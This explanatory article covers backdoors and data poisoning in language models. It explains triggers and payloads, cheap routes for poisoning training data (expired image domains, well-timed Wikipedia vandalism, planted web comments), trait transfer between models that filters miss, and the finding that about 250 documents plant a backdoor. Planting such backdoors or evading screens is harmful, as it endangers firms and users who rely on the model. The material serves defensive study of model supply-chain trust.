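# Whether trained model weights can be trusted: backdoors and data poisoning

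## What it means to trust a model's weights

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Which token comes next depends on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, learned in training. A training program, rather than a programmer, set these numbers by adjusting them in small steps until the model's output fitted a very large body of examples. Nobody can read the resulting file the way a programmer reads code. Someone who can influence the training can therefore put a behaviour into the weights that the developer never asked for and may never notice. The usual method is data poisoning, putting chosen material into the training data to change what the model learns.

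Training runs in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next token of text that the developer has gathered mostly from the web. Post-training then uses worked examples, people's preferences between answers, and rewards to turn the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent, which is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Some developers keep their checkpoints private, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune (train further on a smaller, chosen dataset). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terms and attacks from the US standards agency NIST, note that different organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application building. The model's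 user depends on all of them, usually without having met any of them.

### A backdoored assistant

Suppose a firm downloads a coding assistant that someone else has fine-tuned. For months the assistant writes good code. But whenever a request contains one particular phrase, it writes code that sends its web traffic to a server that a stranger controls. A behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present is called a backdoor. Here the trigger is the phrase, and the payload, which is what the model does in response, is writing code that redirects traffic.

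Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used data poisoning to train backdoors of this kind into small models, and 47 of 48 attempts at the main version succeeded. Some fine-tuning examples, mixed in with ordinary ones, paired a request containing the phrase with code that contacted the wrong server. Training adjusts the weights to fit the examples, so the model learns a rule such as "if this phrase is present, use that server" in the same way it learns legitimate coding habits.

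Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write the attacker's aim as a function with two cases. If *o* is everything the model has in front of it and *t* is the trigger, then

- the model behaves maliciously if *o* contains *t*;
- the model behaves normally otherwise.

An attacker wants the model to misbehave when the trigger appears and to work normally otherwise, because a firm would soon stop using an assistant that always wrote bad code. Boisvert and colleagues therefore measure both the attack success rate (the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears) and the share of tasks the agent still completes. They count an attack as stealthy when both are high. In their experiments with agents that browse the web and use business tools, a small number of poisoned examples was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time.

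An attacker can use the backdoor without an account at the firm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that someone could place a trigger on a website, and it would take effect when a model retrieves the page.

### Three claims inside the word "trusted"

When the firm's security officer asks whether the assistant's weights are trusted, the answer could be about the file, its history, or its behaviour.

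One claim about the file is that it contains the weights the publisher released, which the firm can check reliably. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file, or signs it cryptographically, and the firm confirms that its copy matches. Changing a single weight would make the check fail, so a match rules out tampering between the publisher and the firm. A file that already contained a backdoor when the publisher released it would still pass.

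Someone who makes a claim about the weights' history claims to know which data, starting checkpoint and training steps the developer used, and who carried out the training. This record is the model's provenance. It is more useful than a fingerprint because a reader might spot a dubious supplier in it, but nobody can work out from a list of training documents how a model will respond to a given phrase. Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned items in a large training corpus may be very difficult, so an accurate inventory can include poisoned data that nobody has identified. Boisvert and colleagues describe how even data that a developer generates itself can be poisoned. In their example, a developer has its own trusted model perform tasks on the web and records its actions to train a second model. An attacker who has altered some of the web pages can steer the first model into malicious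 actions, which the second model then learns from the recordings, even if the developer documents every step truthfully.

The firm really wants assurance that the assistant will behave as expected on every input, including those nobody has tried. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), users can easily verify some simple properties of a finished model, but worst-case guarantees are hard to confirm. Even an authentic file with an impeccable history can fail to meet this standard without any attacker, since honestly trained models also make things up. Fingerprints and provenance narrow down who could have planted something in the model, but they are evidence about people. How far such evidence can substitute for evidence about the program is an old question in computer security.

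### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, which the machine runs. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how to hide a backdoor where no one reading the source code would find it.

Thompson's trick uses a program that can print an exact copy of itself, along with any extra code the author includes. It also relies on the C compiler being written in C, so the previous version of the compiler compiles each new one. In Thompson's harmless example, a programmer gives the compiler the numeric code for a special character, builds a new binary, and then deletes the number from the source. The binary still contains the number and supplies it each time someone rebuilds the compiler.

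The third part combines these. Thompson changed the compiler so that it recognised the source of the Unix login command and mistranslated it, producing a login that accepted a password of his own as well as the real one. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen this change, so he added a second: the compiler also recognised its own source and reinserted both changes. Once he had built and installed this version, he could delete both changes from the source. From then on, clean source produced a bugged compiler, which produced a bugged login "with no trace in source anywhere". Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a person who runs untrusted code, and suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the code.

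Much of this applies to weights. The login bug is a backdoor in the sense above, with the secret password as its trigger. In both cases, what people can inspect (source code, or a list of training data) is not what runs. Inheritance also applies, in a weaker form. A firm that fine-tunes a backdoored checkpoint on clean data is like a programmer who compiles clean source with Thompson's compiler, and Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have found backdoors that persist through such training. But Thompson's compiler reinserted the bug each time. Fine-tuning has no such mechanism, so the backdoor survives only to the extent that the new training doesn't change it.

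The comparison fails when it comes to source code. Thompson's attack created a mismatch between readable source code and a binary, which people can look for. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) cites the best-known method, David Wheeler's "diverse double-compiling" (2005). The checker compiles the compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output bit by bit with the suspect binary. If they match, the binary corresponds to its source, which people can read.

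Weights have no source code to compare them with, and the closest equivalent is the training data and training code together. Repeating a large training run is expensive, and small differences in data order or hardware arithmetic produce different weights. Even an exact repetition would not reveal poisoned data, because it would produce the same backdoor and the two files would match. Thompson argued that clean source code does not prove that a program is clean, and a language model does not even have a source text that anyone could establish is clean.

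A binary is also easier to analyze than a set of weights, because each machine instruction has a defined meaning, while a single weight has none on its own. Recent work suggests that AI models can read something from raw weights, but far less than can be read from a program. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra could look at the 17,253 raw weights of a small network and name the game it had learned to play. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reproduced that result, then tested whether Astra could tell which of two small language models was poisoned from their weights alone, without running them. Astra picked the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs when the poison was spread through its whole training, and in 7 of 10 when it was only in some extra training at the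 end. The researchers do not count the second result as good evidence that Astra did better than chance. Astra never found the trigger or described the payload. These models had 190 million weights, far fewer than the assistants people use, and Astra knew that one of the pair was poisoned.

### What 10,000 clean tests establish

A firm that cannot read the weights can still run them. Say it draws 10,000 requests at random from its ordinary work, checks every answer, and finds no failure. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant fails on a random request. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

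*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. It works for *n* above about 30. With *n* = 10,000, the limit is 0.0003, or three failures in 10,000 requests. This limit is useful for ordinary faults, but a service that handles a million requests a day could still fail 300 times a day within it.

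The limit applies only to requests that come from the same source as the tests. Let *q* be the share of ordinary requests that contain the trigger, and *s* the attack success rate. The backdoor adds *q* × *s* to the failure rate on random requests, and the tests constrain only this product. The attacker sets *q* by choosing the trigger phrase. The NIST glossary says the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or the attack would make the model less useful and users suspicious. If the phrase never occurs in the firm's work, *q* is zero, and the assistant passes all 10,000 tests even if *s* is 100%. When the attacker later supplies the phrase, the failure rate on the requests that contain it is *s*.

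More tests barely help. Bulut's models had a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ sequences of three tokens. If each of the 10,000 requests were 1,000 random tokens, the chance that a given three-token trigger appeared anywhere in them would be less than one in a billion. A thousand times as many tests would lower the 3/*n* limit to three in ten million, but the chance of including the trigger would still be below one in a million. These figures are rough because real requests are not random tokens, but the attacker can pick a phrase that real requests never contain.

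The rule also works only if the tester recognises a failure when they see it. One of Bulut's backdoors changed a single character of a server's name, which a tired reviewer could easily miss.

### Who could plant a backdoor

Four parties have the opportunity, with very different degrees of access.

| Party | What it can change | What it cannot change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger publishing on the web | Text that a developer may collect for pretraining | The developer's choice of pages, later training, the weights |
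| A data supplier | The examples it delivers, often for post-training or fine-tuning | The rest of the data, the training run, the weights |
| An insider at the developer | Data, training code, checkpoints, perhaps the records of all three | Whatever internal controls keep out of reach |
| The publisher of a checkpoint | Every weight, and the description and signature that go with the file | What users do with the model after downloading it |

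None of them has to touch the file on its way to the firm, so a valid signature excludes none of them.

A stranger can try to poison a model without anyone's permission because, as Anthropic notes, pretraining text includes personal websites and blog posts. In Anthropic's experiments with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. But the stranger can't know whether the developer will keep the pages, and whatever the model learns from them has to survive all of post-training.

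A data supplier can influence a model's behaviour more directly. In the attack Boisvert and colleagues study, the attacker poses as a vendor of recorded tasks and pairs the trigger with a harmful action. The attacker needs to know what actions the agent can take, which is often public information, but doesn't need access to the weights. There may be many such suppliers, since developers often collect example answers and preference judgements from many people.

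Vassilev and colleagues distinguish control over training data, source code and the model's parameters. An insider, or an outsider with an employee's stolen credentials, may have all three. That person can edit the provenance record along with the model, so the record's reliability depends on how well the people who train the model are separated from the people who keep the records.

The publisher of a checkpoint may be the company that trained the model, or anyone who downloaded an open-weight model, altered it and uploaded the result. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that people can modify downloaded models with little outside oversight and without leaving an audit trail at any provider. A dishonest publisher has complete control over the weights until users fine-tune them, though that fine-tuning may remove the backdoor. A few institutions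 train the models that most others build on, so one bad checkpoint could end up in thousands of products whose makers did nothing wrong.

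## How poisoned data gets into training sets

Text that a stranger puts online to poison a model reaches the training set only if a program called a crawler fetches the page, a second program extracts the readable text from the page's code, and a series of filters lets that text through. In most research on poisoning, the researchers skip these steps. They add poisoned examples to a dataset themselves, train a model on it and measure what the model does. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could get anything into a dataset.

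### Datasets that change after someone catalogues them

Many large collections of captioned images are published as lists of web addresses. The publisher leaves the images out because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so everyone who uses the list has to download them again, sometimes years later. By then, some of the domain names have expired. Anyone can buy an expired domain and decide what the next downloader receives. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who catalogued the image and the person who downloads it get different files.

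Some image datasets are distributed as lists of links, so an attacker can poison them cheaply by buying expired domains that the links still point to. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million images each. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, and on the day it was released, domains that had hosted 0.1% of its images could already be bought for under $1,000 in total. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought some of the expired domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M, and the model they trained on it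 misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. The experiment shows that an attacker could poison a model this way, but it used image models, so it is little evidence of how a language model would react.

If the list includes a fingerprint of every image, like the one that protects a file of weights, the downloader can discard any image that has changed. Six of the datasets now include these fingerprints. But this check also discards harmless images, such as those a website has resized. Of the 3.3 million images in one list from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their fingerprints.

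Text from Wikipedia can be poisoned in a different way. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on twice-monthly snapshots, which preserve any vandalism present when an article is copied. Copying the English edition takes most of a day and follows a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when an article would be copied to within about half an hour in most cases. Without making any edits themselves, they used these predictions and 18 months of edit history, in which about 32% of reversions took more than an hour, to estimate that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the snapshot.

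The 6.5% is more useful as the chance that one edit succeeds than as the share of Wikipedia that someone could poison, which is how the paper describes it and how people often read it. Blocks and rate limits would stop an attacker long before they had edited a large part of an encyclopedia, as the researchers acknowledge, but an attacker who cares about only a few articles can try again at every snapshot. Many smaller editions are easier targets. The median estimate for the other languages was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that volunteers make in that time. This would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with about 50% for a five-minute wait.

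### From a comment box to a training set

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published training corpus. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and an attacker can't know which pages a developer will take from it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who gets around this by writing on a great many pages that belong to other people, in the comments sections. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that such text reaches the training set:

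P(included) = P(page accepts text) × P(text survives crawling and extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

The researchers took pages from a recent Common Crawl archive, replaced existing comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran the altered pages through the published Dolma 3 software. They posted nothing on real websites, but they separately posted comments on private test sites to confirm that a crawler would pick them up.

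| Step | What removes the text | Share that gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a page with comments | Most pages have none | 3.4% |
| Text extraction | Software that strips menus and other material around the main text | 71.9% |
| Rule-based filters | Blocked addresses, unsuitable length, odd symbols, repetition | 28.8% |
| Language filters | Pages that do not look like English | 40.4% |
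| Quality filter | A classifier's low score for the page's topic | 47.1% |
| Deduplication | Pages that duplicate other pages | No further loss |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of pages, and 0.13% get through the whole chain. Many sites also refuse crawlers altogether, but the table omits those losses because Graf and colleagues sampled pages that a crawler had already reached.

The wording of the comment made little difference. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted claims over several rounds, with feedback from the filters after each, but survival did not improve significantly. The filters score whole documents, so whether a 40-word comment survives depends mostly on the article above it. This probably also explains why deduplication had no effect,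 since two different articles with the same comment are still different documents.

The experiments by Anthropic and its partners planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents. Graf and colleagues' figures imply that getting that many into a training set would take about 186,000 attempts on random pages, at a success rate of 0.13%. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million attempts. But most random pages have no comments, and an attacker would skip those. On pages with comments, the same figures imply that about one comment in 25 reaches the training set, so 250 documents would take roughly 6,300 comments.

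The estimate's weakest assumption is that every comment gets posted and stays up until a crawler saves the page. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 had a form that worked without an account. Graf and colleagues also warn that sites may have protections against automated posting that don't show up in a saved page. Commercial developers may filter more strictly than Dolma 3 does, or crawl different sites. The true cost could easily be ten times higher, but anyone who can run a spam campaign could still afford it.

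Automated advertising also lets an outsider put words on thousands of other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues ran the same analysis on it and found that this channel doesn't work. Among more than a million advertising slots in the archive, they found no text advertisements. Most slots were empty placeholders that fill only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When the researchers ran the scripts on 10,000 pages, the advertisements mostly loaded inside separate frames that text extraction can't read, and none of the remaining text came from an advertiser.

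Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. This is a fairly good defence against meaningless planted strings but a poor one against planted claims. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting by GPT-4o-mini preserved only 1.2% of planted strings of random characters and 6.7% of trigger strings attached to harmful answers, but 65.3% of planted claims that one company was better than its competitor. The model drops meaningless strings because they look like noise, but keeps false claims because a rewrite is meant to preserve what the page says.

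The planted comments also changed the models trained on them. Graf and colleagues trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on web text that included comments favouring one of two rival companies. They then measured how often each model preferred the favoured company in comparisons it had not trained on. The largest model preferred it 52.5% of the time without poison, 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, and 71.5% at 0.1%. Before instruction training, plain prose worked about as well as question-and-answer formats. After clean instruction training, the largest model's figures were 51.3%, 53.6% and 54.0%, so most of the effect had gone. The experiment planted a general preference without a trigger, so the drop is not evidence about backdoors.

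### Looking for real attempts

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, although they had searched two image collections for one. They looked for domains that had changed owners and whose images had changed since the collection was published. In the smaller collection, only one domain met both conditions, and it belonged to a speculator whose server answered every request with an advertisement. They found nothing malicious in the larger collection, LAION-400M, either, but they could inspect only a few thousand of the millions of domains with altered images. This is decent evidence that nobody had used expired domains to attack those two collections on a large scale by 2022, but the search didn't cover text datasets or later years.

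A chatbot that repeats a false claim planted across the web may not have learned it in training. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so the claim may have come from a page the chatbot had just retrieved. In that case, it would disappear from the answers as soon as the page was gone. To show that a model learned the claim, an investigator would have to get the same answer with search switched off, and ideally show that a checkpoint from before the campaign answers differently. Finding the planted pages in the training data would show that they were included, but not that they affected the model. Outsiders can rarely search the training data, because most developers don't publish it.

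### Behaviour that appears nowhere in the data

In the attacks described so far, the poisoned examples display the behaviour the model learns from them, so a developer could hope to find them by searching for strange strings, malicious code or slanted claims. But several groups have shown that a model can learn a behaviour that none of its training examples display.

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt without putting either in the training data. Its purpose is benign, to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone trained on it. Every training example pushes a model's weights in some direction. The owner calculates which way the secret prompt and response would push them, then uses a computer to search for other texts that push in nearly the same direction. Training on enough of these texts gives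 a model roughly the weights it would have had if it had trained on the secret pair.

Researchers tested this by training models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights from scratch, using the crafted texts for less than 0.005% of the tokens. They then checked whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. A model that had never trained on the crafted texts would have a 20 in 49,136 chance of passing on each token, or about one in 2,500. The chance of such a model matching the poisoned models' results was below one in 10⁵⁵.

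That is overwhelming evidence that the data affected the model, but it is weaker evidence of a usable backdoor, because the model may not output a token that ranks in its top 20. The method also requires knowing the model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues put the crafted texts straight into the training data. Texts that a computer has assembled token by token to change a model's weights seem unlikely to read like normal prose, so a quality filter or a rewriting step might well remove them.

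Inductive backdoors avoid that problem because their training examples can be ordinary sentences. Jan Betley and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 for backdoors that a model learns by generalising from its examples. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) cites two of their datasets. One consists of facts about Hitler, and a model trained on it takes on a Hitler persona. The other is about Israeli dishes. A reviewer who reads such examples one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, because the model learns the behaviour from what the examples have in common.

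### Traits that pass between models

Developers often train one model on the output of another. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that this can pass on traits that the output doesn't mention. They called this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student now sometimes says cats.

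The original experiments worked when teacher and student were the same model underneath. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes sense of this, and a simplified case shows the idea. Let θ be the weights that both models start from. The teacher has since taken a small training step Δ that gave it the trait, so its weights are θ + Δ. Now take an input *x* that has nothing to do with the trait. The step changes the teacher's output on *x* by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student starts at θ and trains to copy the teacher's output on *x*, with squared error as the measure of the difference, its weights move by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The sign of the product with Δ tells us whether that movement is towards the teacher or away from it:

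Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

Because a square can't be negative, the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher whenever Δ changed the output on *x* at all. Δ was the direction that instilled the trait, so the student also picks up a little of the trait, even if *x* has nothing to do with cats.

The argument requires both models to have the same J. If the student started from different weights, its derivatives are different, so the product is no longer a square and can be positive or negative. The theorem also applies only to small steps, and it gives a direction but not how strong the trait will become.

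Two early results were consistent with the idea that a shared starting model is necessary. Draganov and colleagues note that the effect fell to almost nothing when Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was trained on the output of OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals passed between Qwen and another open model, OLMo, in either direction, and found no transfer. The largest increase was from 11.9% to 13.2%.

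*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) has since shown that subliminal learning doesn't require the teacher and student to share a starting model. The study used families of small models that differ in only one or two respects, such as the initial weights or the order of the training data, and compared every student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students preferred the chosen animal more than any control did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When both the initial weights and the data order differed, only 19% of the students beat every control, which is still well above chance. The median gain was 0.8 points, though a few students gained far more, up to 61 points. Sharing a starting model therefore seems to strongly amplify the effect. These results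 are consistent with the theorem, which says only that sharing is sufficient.

Researchers have not settled how much of this would happen in ordinary practice. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them, and found that transfer was strong only when the addition was intermediate in size. Transfer vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. A Qwen student trained with its standard opening instructions mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers about animals when those instructions were present and 12.9% when they were absent, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues, however, did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-weight model. Nief and colleagues' models were at least 25 times larger, so both results may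 be right.

Researchers also disagree about what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises earlier work that traced most of the transfer to a small set of "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same overall frequencies, which destroys any pattern in their order. This kept 40–92% of the transfer in one model family and 5–36% in another. Where frequencies matter as much as in the first family, a developer could in principle notice the shift by counting how often each number appears across the dataset, although no single line would look odd.

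Other routes leave even less to inspect. In one of Tang and colleagues' set-ups, the student wrote all the training text and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. Preferences still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trait can pass through the scores a judge model gives to a student's answers, though the transfer was not reliable in many of the 48 combinations tested. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which the attacker only filters existing pairs of better and worse answers, keeping those whose better answer a biased model would favour most. Students trained on the selected pairs acquire more of the bias, even when they are different models from the one that scored the pairs.

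A supplier of model-written training examples is in a much better position to use these methods than a stranger who writes comments on websites. *Phantom Transfer* is about such a supplier. Draganov and colleagues told a teacher model to feel warmly about a target, for example the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer 52,000 everyday instructions briefly. They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, or in which another model detected any positive feeling towards it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching short answers. After training on such data from Google's Gemma 3, GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favourite in 80% of the relevant tests and the United Kingdom in 50%, while models trained on clean data stayed near zero. The teacher and student came from different companies, so a shared starting model can't explain this. Draganov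 and colleagues suspect that models learn similar associations between turns of phrase and subjects during pretraining, but they haven't identified which ones.

They also built a version with a trigger. In half of its 50,000 examples, the instructions leaned faintly towards Reagan and the answers leaned faintly towards Catholicism. The resulting models favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned Reagan. The filters could not recognise the trigger or the payload in any training example.

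### What screening catches

Draganov and colleagues tested the same two screens on several kinds of poison. One flags examples whose words are unusually frequent compared with a reference dataset. The other uses a language model, GPT-5.1-mini, as a judge. In every row except the first, the defender had inside knowledge, since the word screen used a clean version of the same data as its reference and the judge received a description of the attack.

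| Poison | Caught by word frequency | Caught by the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible trigger word, defender not informed | 100% | 100% |
| Facts about Hitler | 100% | 100% |
| Israeli dishes | 0% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, Catholicism | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Phantom Transfer, Reagan | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| Phantom Transfer, Stalin | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| Phantom Transfer, United Kingdom | 5.4% | 5.8% |

Screening is worth doing because it stops crude attacks, which are the ones most people could carry out. A judge that knew what the attacker was after also caught both of Betley and colleagues' datasets, in which no single example has to be suspicious. But a real defender has to guess the attacker's aim.

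Inside knowledge hardly helped against Phantom Transfer. The detection rates were about the same as the rates at which uninformed versions of the screens mistakenly flagged clean data (3.6% for word frequency and 7.8% for the judge), which suggests that the screens were mostly removing examples at random. After the informed judge had cleaned the data, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 64% of tests. Having another model paraphrase every answer lowered that to 60%. The tests were hard on the defender because nearly every example in the main datasets was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues diluted the poison with clean examples, its strength depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples, so a few hundred poisoned examples in a large corpus would probably have no effect.

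Looking at a dataset as a whole may work better than judging its examples individually. The method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* searches for an instruction that would account for the data's hidden slant. From the selected answer pairs, it recovered instructions that reflected the planted trait. That would tell a developer that a batch is tainted, and roughly how, but not which examples are responsible. This may be enough for a batch from one supplier, since the developer can reject all of it, but developers can't reject all data from the web.

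For pretraining data, then, the question is how many poisoned pages a screen has to catch. Suppose *m* of them get past the ordinary filters, and the screen's recall, the share of poisoned pages it catches, is *r*. Then *m*(1 − *r*) remain, and keeping that below 250 requires

*r* > 1 − 250/*m*

To cut the number of poisoned pages to 250, a screen needs a recall of 50% if 500 arrive, 90% if 2,500 arrive, and 99% if 25,000 arrive. A screen with a recall of 90% forces the attacker to post ten times as many pages, but it doesn't rule out the attack. Nor is 250 a safe limit, because that many were enough in one set of experiments, and a cautious developer would want to end up far below it.

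Filtering with high recall also removes clean documents. If a judge wrongly flags 7.8% of them, filtering a corpus of a billion would delete 78 million, which few developers would accept. The informed judge wrongly flagged only 0.07% in the Hitler test, a rate that would delete 700,000 documents, which hardly matters for training. But if the corpus held 2,500 poisoned documents and the judge caught them all, only about one in 280 flagged documents would be poisoned, so a person checking them for evidence of an attack would mostly be reading clean ones.

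The developer doesn't know *r* either. Draganov and colleagues could measure it because they made the poison themselves. A developer can measure a screen's recall only on attacks that someone has already described, and in the results above, recall ranges from 0% to 100% depending on the attack and the screen.

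## How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Before 2025, researchers who studied poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training set. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, set that share at 0.1%, or a billion tokens for every trillion. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights and tried four attacks, three of which still had a measurable effect after post-training. The simplest, a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish when the trigger appears, still worked when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned.

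If attackers need to poison a fixed share of the training data, large models are safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens for each weight. Under that rule, a model 20 times larger has 20 times as much training text, so the attacker has to write 20 times as much and get all of it past the filters. But Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens. The 0.1% they poisoned was always 100 million tokens, so we can't tell from their main results whether the share or the amount mattered.

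### A fixed number of documents in a growing training set

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data. This study by Anthropic and its partners is the source of the 250-document figure. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

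Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, then contained the trigger, then a long run of random tokens. The backdoor was the same kind that Zhang and colleagues had used, and Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it in a pretrained model without any further training. Their measure was the rise in perplexity, a number that says how improbable a text is, token by token. If *pᵢ* is the probability of the *i*-th token given the tokens before it, a text of *n* tokens has

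perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

If a model gives every token in a text a one-in-20 chance, for example, the text's perplexity is 20. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Text was already visibly degraded when perplexity rose by 50.

No model reliably learned the backdoor from 100 documents. With 250, the backdoor worked at every model size. In Anthropic's charts, the final rise in perplexity is about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 520 for the other three. The 13-billion-weight model therefore had a stronger backdoor than the smallest one, although poison made up a much smaller part of its training set.

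The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The table compares those 250 documents with the number of documents of the same length that the 0.1% assumption would have required.

| Weights | Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share that 250 documents make up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.001% |
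| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, the old assumption overstated the attacker's work by a factor of about 600. The earlier result for gibberish is fairly consistent with the new findings when converted to a token count, since 0.001% of 100 billion tokens is one million, a little over twice 420,000.

The timing of learning is better evidence than the final scores that a backdoor needs a constant number of poisoned documents. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, perplexity began to climb after 20 to 25% of training, when a model had processed 100 to 125 of them. In the runs with 250, perplexity began to climb in the three larger models at 45 to 60% of training, after 110 to 150 poisoned documents. Although the poison rate differed by a factor of two, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number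 of documents. The exception was the 600-million-weight model, which needed about 190 in the runs with 250.

Souly and colleagues tested only three counts of poisoned documents, so the threshold for this backdoor could be anywhere between 100 and 250. They also didn't vary the typical length of the documents, so we don't know whether the threshold depends on the number of documents or the number of tokens. The difference matters a lot for attacks that use short texts.

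### Spreading the poison out

To check that the result wasn't specific to gibberish, Souly and colleagues planted a second backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German after the trigger. This is a controlled change rather than a collapse of the model's output, so it is somewhat closer to what an attacker might want. They used the 6.9-billion-weight model from Pythia, an open family whose developers published intermediate checkpoints and everything needed to resume training from them. Starting from the halfway checkpoint, they varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, regardless of the poison rate. The backdoor was also fairly precise, since the trained models mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger.

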